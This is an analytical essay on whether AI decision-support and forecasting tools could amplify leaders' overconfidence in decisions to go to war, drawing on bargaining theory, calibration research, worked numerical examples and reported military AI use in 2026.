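# AI decision support as an amplifier of overconfidence and bias in decisions to go to war

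## Overconfidence, war and the tools now advising commanders

Overconfidence means rating one's chances, abilities or knowledge higher than the evidence warrants. Historians and political scientists have long counted it among the causes of war, because a leader who overrates the odds of victory may accept a fight that a better-informed leader would avoid. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are now adopting software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to sort information, forecast events and suggest plans. This software might correct a leader's bad estimate of how a war would go, or it might make that estimate look better founded than it is.

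Scholars call a state's decision to begin a war or military intervention the "resort to force" and distinguish it from the conduct of war, which is how the state fights afterwards. Most public evidence about military AI concerns the conduct of war. Some of it is relevant to the decision to start a war, but a finding about picking targets does not necessarily hold for a cabinet choosing between an ultimatum and an invasion.

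### Overconfidence and related errors

*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) defines confidence as the probability a person gives to an outcome, and overconfidence as confidence above the true likelihood. Its example is a tennis player who expects to win 75 percent of his matches and loses them all. Overconfidence is harder to identify in war, because a general who saw a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and lost it may have judged badly or had bad luck. Researchers address this by collecting many judgments and checking whether the things people call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. This match between stated confidence and results is called calibration.

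Overprecision is the narrower fault of being too sure of an estimate, so that the stated range of error is too small. In a standard test, which appears in The Decision Lab's *Overconfidence*, people give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the length of the Nile. The ranges people give are often too narrow. Suppose a general staff expects a campaign to last five to six months when the evidence supports no range narrower than two months to three years. The staff is overprecise even if the middle of its range is sensible, and a pessimistic staff can make the same mistake.

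National security officials do poorly on tests of whether their confidence matches their accuracy. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments about whether statements on world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. These were quick survey answers, however, and more considered analysis may produce different results. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the forecasts underconfident.

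None of this shows that overconfident people start fights. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested that link in a 2006 wargame experiment, which Kahneman and Renshon describe in *Hawkish Biases* (2009). The players, not all of them students, came from the area around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before the game, they ranked themselves against the other players. Over a computer network, each then played a political leader in a dispute with an opponent. In each of the six rounds, players could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. They also divided their country's fictional wealth among the military, infrastructure and cash reserves. The researchers paid everyone for taking part and told them to expect a bonus for winning. Players could win in several ways, with no single strategy dominating.

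The researchers could detect overconfidence from the self-rankings without knowing anyone's true odds, because half of any group has to finish in the bottom half. If most players expect to finish near the top, many of them must be wrong. Players were generally too optimistic, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. Looking back in 2012, Johnson and colleagues reported that the men were overconfident but the women were not, and that more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

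The experiment supports a link between overconfidence and attack but does not establish its cause. The researchers measured players' confidence rather than manipulating it, so another trait, such as a taste for competition, could have produced both the high self-rankings and the attacks. They also worried that people in a wargame may simply be trying to win. For the 2012 study, they therefore gave 130 men at the University of California, Santa Barbara, three written crises (a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America) and asked each man to choose, as US president, among some form of concession, negotiation and military attack. Men who were more confident that their chosen policy would work chose more aggressive policies. The study could measure confidence but not overconfidence, because nobody can know whether an imaginary policy would have succeeded. Neither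 experiment involved a machine adviser or real military forces.

Several other errors push estimates of war in the same direction. McDermott, in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, describes the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to take less time and cost less than similar past projects, and gives Vladimir Putin's expectation of a three-day war in Ukraine as an example. She also describes the illusion of validity, excessive faith in a prediction because the data behind it tell a coherent story. In one experiment she cites, people judged a nuclear war following a clash between NATO and the Soviet Union to be more likely than a nuclear war of any kind, which cannot be correct, since the first is a case of the second. In groupthink, members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of agreement. A leader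 can encourage this. Jimmy Carter, tired of his secretary of state's opposition to the 1980 hostage rescue in Iran, held the decisive meetings when he knew the secretary could not attend. Groups often improve analysis, but Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, thought that individual biases, if anything, get worse at the level of groups, organisations and states.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that almost all the biases psychologists had recently uncovered favour hawks, meaning people inclined to suspicion and aggression in a conflict and to less trust when a settlement is possible. The biases make a hawk's arguments to a leader more persuasive than they deserve to be. One of these biases is overconfidence. Another is the habit of explaining an adversary's hostile acts by its character and its friendly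 acts by its circumstances, so that nothing the adversary does can count in its favour. A third is the tendency to take risks when facing a loss. Offered a certain loss of $900 or a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble, although the average loss is the same. The leaders of a losing side face a similar choice.

Kahneman and Renshon presented the biases as hypotheses for historians to check, and most of their evidence came from experiments unrelated to conflict. They conceded that people may be as optimistic about negotiation as about war before a quarrel has hardened, and that a suspicious reading of an enemy is sometimes right, as it would have been with Hitler. Their list remains the best short statement of why errors about war might not cancel out. If they don't, an adviser that repeats human errors unchanged will, on balance, favour hawkish choices. McDermott expects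 AI to magnify those errors, because models built from human input often magnify human biases. Her evidence is sexist content, which is only indirect evidence about how AI would estimate the chances of victory.

### What a decision-support system does

An AI decision-support system uses AI to sort information, forecast or recommend, but a human makes the decision, so the software can improve or worsen that person's judgment. An automated defence, by contrast, might answer a cyberattack with force before any official had considered the matter. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, treat these as the two ways existing AI could enter a decision to go to war.

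Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best-documented example. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, pieced together how the system works from demonstrations, interviews and company papers. The software first brings data into one place. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Image-recognition models then search satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around possible targets, and an analyst confirms or corrects each label. Another algorithm ranks the aircraft and weapons available for a target by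 factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, add another layer to these tools. An analyst can ask a question in plain English and get back a summary or a set of proposed courses of action (alternative plans). A former technology chief of the project told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models also help analysts interpret what an adversary intends.

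Forecasting systems estimate what an adversary will do next by finding patterns in past cases and applying them to new data. According to Erskine and Miller, the consultancy Rhombus Power has reportedly tested such systems to anticipate attacks, and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested a tool to predict attacks by the Taliban.

Mistakes are easier to catch in some of these jobs than in others. An analyst who doubts a yellow box can check another sensor, but has no comparable way to check a machine's reading of a foreign leader's intentions, and may not find out whether it was right until there is a war.

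### What is in use in late 2026

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said that same month that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

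Maven's largest test has been the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before it existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. The system's performance is harder to establish. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on it when Al-Monitor (2026) covered the question in April, and in late November the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry into a first-day strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed more than 150 people.

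Planning software is at an earlier stage. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials at a Nellis Air Force Base centre in Las Vegas. In one trial, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In a later trial, seven teams, alongside American, Canadian and British operators, built tools to write courses of action for a simulated battle. According to Air Force results given in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools took under a minute and up to 97 percent of their plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

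The comparison is between the best machine and typical human performance. Richards and Arrington (2026) point out in *The Machine Staff* that the winning tool also had help, since its maker had cleaned the spreadsheets and translated the written material beforehand. A plan counted as "viable" if it could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, even if the country should never have started the war.

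The US military now uses language models both on classified networks and for office work. Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on those networks, and it supplied Maven's language functions in early 2026. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude during the strikes on Iran for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". By then, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has since made agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX for classified work. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds. In August it added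 a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, for planning and logistics documents.

### Fighting a war and deciding on one

Nearly everything in this inventory helps a military fight, and there is little public evidence about AI's role in the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller introduced a special issue of 13 research articles on the subject in January 2026, and they could report only an indirect role, through the intelligence that reaches leaders, and the tests of attack prediction. They forecast that direct use was "imminent and inevitable". The reported simulations with Claude come closest to direct use, but the reporting places them during the strikes and does not show that anyone considered a machine's estimate before ordering the attack. Governments have reasons to keep such use secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that it never happens.

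Tools for fighting may still shape what leaders expect of a war. Before and during the Iran campaign, American officials spoke of AI as a source of dominance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that it helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. An article in Defense One (2026) had similarly argued in March that nothing in the system connects the targets to the aims of the war. Feldstein's remark is one observer's reading of a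 war already under way, and it cannot show that Maven made anyone readier to begin it. But it does describe a plausible route to overconfidence, in which success at a task that software does well raises leaders' hopes for an outcome the software never assessed.

It is unclear whether AI advice would make leaders' estimates of a war more accurate or only more confident. It might correct overconfident leaders, because the software can draw on the whole record of past wars and has no career to protect. Officials who are right 57 percent of the time when they claim 90 percent certainty have a lot to gain from even a moderately good forecaster. But the software learns from human records and works on questions framed by people who already expect to win, so it might repeat their assumptions with numbers attached. Leaders would then make the same mistakes as before with fewer doubts, and go to war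 more often.

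## How biased estimates remove the room for a settlement

A leader who overrates the odds of victory may still settle. Fighting harms both sides, so there is normally a deal that would leave each of them better off than war, and a small misjudgment does not eliminate it. The political scientist James Fearon set out this reasoning in a model that has become the usual starting point for formal work on the causes of war. Analysts can use the same model to calculate how large two governments' errors must be before no deal satisfies both, and therefore how much an AI adviser would have to change their estimates to prevent a settlement.

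### The bargaining model

Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that wars cost lives and money, so both sides would gain by agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the war would end in. Showing that each side expected the benefits of war to exceed its costs is not enough to explain a war, because a bargain could have given each of them more. An explanation also has to show why the two governments failed to reach such a bargain.

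Suppose countries A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of land that they can divide at any point. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. War has a cost of cA for A and cB for B, both measured as fractions of the prize's value. On average, fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

A prefers any share above p − cA to war. B would rather let A have any share below p + cB than fight, because B then keeps more than it could expect from fighting. The shares between those two points form the bargaining range, where both sides prefer a settlement to fighting. The range is cA + cB wide, so it exists whenever war is costly. In Fearon's illustration, two people can divide $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split between $31 and $69 makes both better off.

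The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling on war for its own sake, which Fearon thought was true of nearly all leaders, with Hitler a possible exception. The result also assumes that the prize can be divided. Fearon thought this was true in most disputes, at least in principle, because states can add money or other issues to a deal.

### How much error the costs of war can absorb

If each side overrates its own chance of winning, A by eA and B by eB, then A holds out for at least p + eA − cA, and B concedes at most p − eB + cB. A settlement that satisfies both exists only if the two sides' errors in their own favour, eA + eB, add up to no more than their joint costs, cA + cB.

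Scholars call it mutual optimism when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. Mutual optimism rules out a deal only when the excess over one is at least as large as the joint costs of war.

The table gives an example in which the true odds are even and war costs each side 0.1.

| Situation | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Least A will accept | Most B will concede to A | Room for a deal |
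|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Each side overrates itself by 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| AI adds 0.03 to each error | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.49 | None |
| AI halves each error | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Both sides overrate A by 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Without AI, the two governments can barely reach a settlement. If AI advisers raise each government's estimate of its chance of winning by three percentage points, A demands at least 51 percent of the prize and B offers at most 49, so they cannot settle. If the advisers instead halve the errors in those estimates, the range of deals both sides would accept is three times as wide as it is without AI.

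The 0.03 and the halving are hypothetical, and the same change would matter much less in other conditions. If each side had begun with an error of only 0.02, an extra 0.03 would have left plenty of room for a settlement. If the two sides' combined losses from fighting exceeded the value of the whole prize, as they might in a nuclear war, a deal would exist even if both were certain of winning. A biased adviser is therefore most dangerous when leaders already overestimate their chances and expect small losses from war relative to the stakes.

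Only the sum of the errors matters, so one badly mistaken government is enough to rule out a settlement. Accurate advice to just one government can do harm for the same reason. Suppose A overrates its chances by 0.25 and B underrates its own by 0.10. The errors sum to 0.15, less than the joint cost of war of 0.20, so B's excessive caution keeps the peace. If B alone then gets a perfect forecast, it will concede less, the sum will rise to 0.25, and no settlement will be acceptable to both. Giving both governments the same forecast would restore the range of acceptable settlements to its full width.

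### When both sides use similar models

In the last row of the table, both governments trust the same wrong forecast. A thinks it has a 58 percent chance of winning and B thinks it has 42 percent. Because B underrates itself by as much as A overrates itself, the two errors cancel and the range is as wide as if both had been right. But it has moved from 0.40–0.60 to 0.48–0.68, so B will probably accept a worse deal than its real strength would have earned. This does not by itself cause a war, though it may cause trouble later if B discovers the mistake.

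Governments that use similar software can still get different forecasts. A model might overrate a particular country, perhaps because its training data exaggerate the quality of that country's forces. If both governments use that model, they share the error. A model might instead overrate whichever country is using it, because its output tends to match its users' views or because each general staff enters its own optimistic assumptions. Two copies of that model could give A and B a 61 percent chance of winning each, which would remove the room for a settlement. Tools that each government builds from its own records and doctrine could have the same result.

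Relying on shared models has another drawback, which the bargaining model leaves out. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that shared AI architectures reduce the variety of judgment that commanders need to recognise deception and surprise. They call this "algorithmic monoculture". They write about command in Western forces, but their concern also applies to two rivals. If both rely on the same model and it is wrong, neither may have a dissenting estimate that would expose the error, and a settlement could rest on it for years.

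Shared errors leave the range of possible settlements intact only when they concern who would win. Fearon shows that a shared belief in the advantage of attacking first can leave no settlement that would hold. If both sides think that striking first would raise the attacker's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.62, and war would cost each side 0.1, then each wants more than 0.52 of the prize to refrain from attacking. Those shares add up to more than the whole prize. Both sides would still prefer a division to a war, but neither could trust the other to keep to it. Fearon doubted that such fears often close the range completely, and thought it more likely that they narrow it and make other causes of war worse. Two governments whose similar models exaggerate the value of surprise would have this problem even if their estimates agreed.

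### Underestimated costs and overprecision

A government can also judge the odds correctly but underestimate the costs of war. This narrows the range in the same way as overestimating its chance of victory, because a country that expects low costs demands more to avoid war. If A and B in the example both knew that the odds were even but put their costs at 0.02 instead of 0.10, the range would shrink to 0.48–0.52, though it would not close as long as each expected some cost.

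Underestimating the cost of war can prevent a settlement when both sides also overrate their chances of victory. In the earlier case, each side overrates its chances by 0.08. If AI leaves those estimates alone but lowers each side's expected cost from 0.10 to 0.07, A again demands 0.51 and B again offers at most 0.49, just as if AI had added 0.03 to each side's estimate of its chances. But shared errors about cost do not cancel, because two governments that trust the same overly optimistic estimate of casualties and expense will both ask for more.

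Overprecision, being too sure of an estimate, can leave a government's average estimate unchanged, so the range of possible settlements can stay as wide as before. The danger is that the government makes an offer outside that range. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, analyse a crisis in which one state makes a final offer and the other accepts it or fights. The state making the offer does not know how strong its opponent is. A generous offer would satisfy even a strong opponent, while a low one concedes less but risks war.

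A numerical example shows how false certainty affects that choice. B must make an offer without knowing whether A's chance of winning is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, though A knows. If war costs each side 0.1, A would settle for 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 respectively. Suppose B's evidence supports probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 percent for those three strengths. B's best offer is then 0.5, which A always accepts and which leaves B with 0.5. Offering 0.4 would leave B with only 0.48 on average, because A would fight if its chance of winning were 0.6.

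Suppose an AI assessment gives B the same average but changes the probabilities to 10, 80 and 10 percent. An offer of 0.4 now appears to be worth 0.57 to B, so B makes it, expecting a 10 percent risk of war when the real risk is 40 percent. The assessment does not overstate B's average chances, so a reviewer who checked only its central estimate would find it accurate. Overprecision can also prevent a war, since a state that is too sure of its opponent's strength will offer more than it has to.

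### Hidden facts and biased readings

Fearon lists three reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win. Emotion may distort their judgment, as when leaders believe patriotic claims about the courage of their soldiers. War is also so complicated that analysts working from the same facts can reach different conclusions. The third reason is private information, meaning things one side knows about its strength or resolve that the other does not.

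Fearon built his theory on private information because he wanted to explain wars between fully rational leaders. He relied on the economist John Harsanyi's argument that two fully rational people with the same information must reach the same estimate. Fearon did not dismiss emotion or complexity as causes of real wars, and most of the errors an AI system might add are of that kind.

Rational leaders who disagree about the odds of a war because each side has private information could agree on the odds and find a deal if they showed each other their forces and plans, but they have reasons to hide things or bluff. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had excellent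 intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. Announcing this would not have worked, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined the plan.

Disclosure does not help if the two sides read the same facts differently. If A and B exchange complete and truthful records of their forces, and each enters them into a system trained on its own exercises, where its own doctrine usually wins, each system may still give its owner a 61 percent chance of winning. People show a similar bias without software. In experiments with mock lawsuits, participants playing the plaintiff and the defendant read identical case files and still tended to expect a judgment in their own favour. Mock lawsuits are very different from decisions about war, but hidden evidence could not have caused the difference in expectations.

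An AI adviser could therefore raise the risk of war even between countries that inspect each other's bases and keep no important secrets. To fix the problem, the governments would need better estimates rather than more openness.

Better estimates would not prevent every war. Fearon's model includes preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks because it cannot trust a rising rival to honour today's bargain once that rival is stronger. This can happen even when both states agree on the odds of victory now and in ten years' time.

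### Whether rational opponents can be mutually optimistic

One serious objection to the idea that optimism on both sides leads to war is that an enemy's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength, which a sensible leader should take into account. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) explains this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own and decide whether to bet that it is higher. If both agree to bet, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1 and each pays a small fee. Alice is tempted to bet with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob would reason the same way, so if he agrees to bet, he must have at least a 4. Alice's 4 can then do no better than tie, so she should bet only with a 5 or 6. Bob can work this out too, which makes a 5 a losing bet. A 6 could then only tie with another 6 and lose the fee, so neither of them ever bets.

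Fey and Ramsay proved that rational opponents with secret reports about troops and allies never go to war under three conditions: the two sides begin with the same beliefs before receiving the reports, war happens only if both stand firm, and either can choose a settlement instead. The result still holds under some failures of reasoning, including a leader's habit of ignoring bad news.

Fey and Ramsay's theorem no longer rules out war if a leader dismisses the true state of affairs as impossible, or if the two sides begin with different beliefs for reasons unrelated to information. They also proved that, in their framework, differing initial beliefs are mathematically equivalent to certain faults in processing information. Biased AI could create either exception. An extremely overprecise forecast may give no weight to the true state of affairs, and national systems trained on different records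 may give the two sides different initial beliefs. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about governments that rely on such tools.

A settlement also depends on leaders drawing the right inference from their opponent's behaviour. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) models people who know how strong rivals tend to be and how often they themselves would win, but do not connect the two. In one version, two states each hold resources of either 10 or 0, and the winner of a war takes everything. A state with 10 may estimate the value of war by multiplying its average chance of winning by the average prize. But the larger prize comes from a rich rival, which is harder to beat. If a rich state beats a poor one 90 percent of the time and war costs the winner 0.5, the state would value war at 10.15, compared with 10 for peace, when the correct value is 9.15. An AI briefing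 that gave a leader only an overall probability of victory and an overall estimate of the gains would encourage the same mistake.

Slantchev and Tarar disputed the theorem's relevance even to rational leaders. They pointed out that in Fey and Ramsay's setup, one side can impose peace on another that would rather fight. They gave the example of a war worth 0.25 to each side and a settlement that gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side would do better to attack, but the rules let the first prevent it by choosing to negotiate. Real states can't do this, so they have to offer the other side enough to make it prefer peace.

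An enemy's firmness in a crisis reveals less than a willingness to bet on a dice roll. Someone with a poor roll has no reason to accept a bet, but a weak state has good reason to act as if it were ready for war, because it may win concessions. Its opponent cannot tell strength from bluff, and so may reasonably stay optimistic. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, war occurs when one state thinks its opponent is probably weak, makes a low offer and turns out to be facing a strong opponent. If a strong opponent would win 60 percent of the time and a weak one 40 percent, and war costs each side 0.1, the low offer is the better choice whenever the opponent is more likely to be weak than strong.

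Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, adds that an enemy may be willing to fight because it cares deeply about the issue, even if it expects to lose. A state can therefore infer little about an enemy's intelligence reports from its eagerness to fight. Debs argues that Russian officials in 1914 had little confidence in victory but preferred war anyway, and that mutual optimism between rational states is therefore possible.

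In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) replied that only one side in Slantchev and Tarar's model has a secret, so the optimism is not really mutual. They compared the problem to an office shared by two students, where the light is often on when both are in, but one student is enough to switch it on. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), they studied crises in which both sides have secrets about their strength and either can start a war. They found that mutual optimism was never necessary for war and was sometimes not sufficient. The possibility that one side would be optimistic was enough to create some risk of war. War could even occur between two pessimistic states, because each may reason that its decision matters only if the other chooses not to start a war, which suggests that the other is weak.

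The dispute does little to weaken the case against biased advice. These scholars disagree about what rational leaders would do with hidden information, and their disagreement doesn't cover a leader whose adviser supplies a false estimate. Fey and Ramsay's later result is also a reason to worry even if bad advice makes only one government overconfident.

### Telling bias from secrecy

Showing that biased beliefs caused a particular war is much harder, because bias and ignorance can lead to the same decisions. In 1904, a Russian general who despised the Japanese army would have given the same estimate and refused the same offers as one who simply knew little about it. Fearon attributes much of the disagreement to Japanese secrets, but he also cites the historian Ian Nish, who wrote that many Russians scorned Japan's forces. Nish thought Japanese secrecy might have led to this scorn.

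Leaders' statements are poor evidence of their beliefs. Debs notes that predicting a quick victory helps a leader motivate troops and protect his reputation, even if he privately expects to lose. Fey and Ramsay suggest that Germany's decision in 1914 may have owed more to fear of Russia's growing strength than to optimism. *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If an AI-advised government started a war, historians would face all of these difficulties, and classified software would make the decision even harder to explain.

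Researchers can separate the effects of bias and hidden facts more easily in a model than in a leader. They can give a model a file on a dispute and ask it to advise A, then give a fresh copy the same file and ask it to advise B. Both copies have the same information, so hidden facts cannot explain any disagreement between them. If the model gives A a 58 percent chance of winning and gives B the same chance, the total is 116 percent. The extra 16 points are an error, which researchers can measure without knowing who would have won.

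## Why wars are hard for machines to predict

A model contradicts itself if it gives each side a 58 percent chance of winning, but even estimates that add up to 100 percent can be wrong. Only a record of past forecasts and results can show how far to trust a model's estimates. A weather service builds such a record within months because it makes a forecast every day and sees the result the next. No human or machine has a comparable record of forecasting wars between states, because these wars are too rare and too different from one another.

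A government in a crisis may want three forecasts: whether war will break out, who would win, and what the war would cost. A leader considering an attack mostly needs estimates of victory and cost, since the outbreak is his own decision. An outbreak forecast matters more to a government that fears an attack and might strike first to prevent it.

### Whether war will break out

The standard record of wars since 1816 comes from the Correlates of War, an academic project. Its *COW War Data, 1816 – 2007* lists 95 wars between states, or about one every two years. Today's 190 or so states form about 18,000 pairs, nearly all of which stay at peace in any given year. A model trained on this record therefore learns from very many peaceful cases and very few wars.

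The base rate of an event is how often it happens in the whole class of comparable cases. When the base rate is very low, most alarms are false, even if the model is good. Suppose war breaks out in one of every 1,000 cases, which would already be a far more dangerous group than the average pair of states. A model catches 90 percent of the wars and wrongly flags 5 percent of the peaceful cases. In 100,000 cases, it would produce these results:

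| | War follows | Peace continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 percent, come before a war. For half the alarms to be right, the model would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 peaceful cases.

The alarms are still useful. A flagged case is about 18 times as likely to end in war as the average case, which justifies sending a diplomat or ordering more satellite pictures, but not striking first. An official who has heard that the model flags 90 percent of wars may wrongly take an alarm to mean a 90 percent chance of attack.

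Accuracy figures don't prevent this mistake. The model in the example is right in 95 percent of all cases, but a program that always answers "no war" is right in 99.9 percent. An article from United Nations University credits machine-learning models with "impressive accuracy" in forecasting conflict, but high accuracy alone doesn't show that a model can predict wars.

Changes in the level of violence within a country are much more common than wars between states, so forecasters have more cases to learn from. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) tested forecasts of whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would exceed 130 percent of their recent level over a 30-day period. They did in 132 of 660 test cases from 22 countries, or one in five. The best method overall was a simple statistical regression that used eleven measures of recent violence and no information about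 which country they came from. It predicted more than half of the escalations, but only 23 to 33 percent of its alarms were right, depending on the group of countries.

Two older language models did worse overall. Llama-3.3-70B predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries, such as Myanmar and South Sudan, that get little English-language coverage relative to the amount of violence they suffer. GPT-4o did not predict escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into violent and peaceful instead of forecasting.

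The comparison was uneven because the regression had data on recent violence, while the models had only the country's name and the dates. But the models' overall scores fell when Nemkova gave them three months of event counts, which are a poorer guide to deaths than the death figures the regression used. Newer models may not have this fault. If they do, they would be least useful in a crisis between states that have long been at peace, when a warning would matter most.

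### Who would win

Only wars that states fought have winners, so the record for this question is the same 95 wars, and few of them resemble any particular dispute. Suppose a planner asks about invading a smaller neighbour, and the system finds ten comparable wars, of which the attacker won eight. This gives an estimated 80 percent chance of victory, but ten cases are too few to make the estimate precise. By the usual statistical standard, eight victories in ten are consistent with any true rate from about 44 to 97 percent. At a true rate of 44 percent, attackers would still win eight or more wars out of ten about one time in 40, and at just over 97 percent, they would win eight or fewer about as often.

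More cases would only slowly narrow the estimated range for the chance of victory. Eighty victories in 100 comparable wars would still leave a range of about 71 to 87 percent, and the whole list of wars since 1816 contains fewer than 100 of any kind.

Two governments could therefore draw very different estimates from the same ten wars, both consistent with the record. The attacker might put its chance of winning at 90 percent, while the defender puts each side's chance at 50 percent. Their estimates of their own chances then add up to 140 percent. If each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting, as in the earlier bargaining example, that 40-point excess is twice the largest that would still allow a settlement. A program that reported "80 percent" without the range would hide how uncertain the estimate was.

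The cases are also open to dispute. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) applied the Correlates of War project's own rules and found that more than 30 percent of the 95 wars needed a correction to at least one basic fact: whether the war belonged on the list, who took part, who started it or how it ended. Changing one result in a set of ten moves an estimate of 80 percent to 70 or 90. The result can also depend on how researchers divide up a war. The project has a second dataset that treats each pair of opponents separately, and the winner of a pair may differ from the winner of the whole war. France, for example, lost to Germany in 1940 but finished the Second World War on the winning side.

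### What a war would cost

Public systems for forecasting war concentrate on deaths rather than on how much a war will cost or how long it will last. The best known is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) developed. It uses machine learning to issue monthly forecasts of violent conflict up to three years ahead. According to PRIO, it projected the most battle deaths in 2026 in Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria.

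Iran was not among the five places on the list, although war began there in February. That was not necessarily an error, since the list ranks places by deaths and a major war can fall outside the top five. But armed groups or states were already fighting in all five places in 2025, and it is much easier to predict that a conflict will continue than that a new one will begin, which is the forecast a government considering a new war needs.

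VIEWS has also tried to get forecasters to state how uncertain they are. For *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts that gave probabilities for a range of possible death tolls, which was new in conflict forecasting. The organisers chose to score the entries on events that had not yet happened, from July 2024 to June 2025. One of the three scoring measures, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), is the interval score, which directly penalises overprecision.

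The interval score adds the width of a forecaster's range to a penalty for any result outside it, and a lower score is better. For a range that should contain the result 90 percent of the time, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the result to the nearest end of the range. Suppose a general staff expects a campaign of five to six months when the evidence supports only a range of two months to three years. If the war lasts a year, the narrow forecast scores 1 for its width in months and 120 for missing by six months, a total of 121. The wide forecast scores 34 for its width and has no penalty. Leaders may still find the narrow forecast more useful when they read it, because they can't learn how inaccurate it was until afterwards.

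Language models can also forecast how long a war will last. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) questioned five models about the Iran war at 11 points between February 27, the day before the first strikes, and March 6. At each point, the models received only news published by then. The war began after their training data ended, so they could not recall what had happened.

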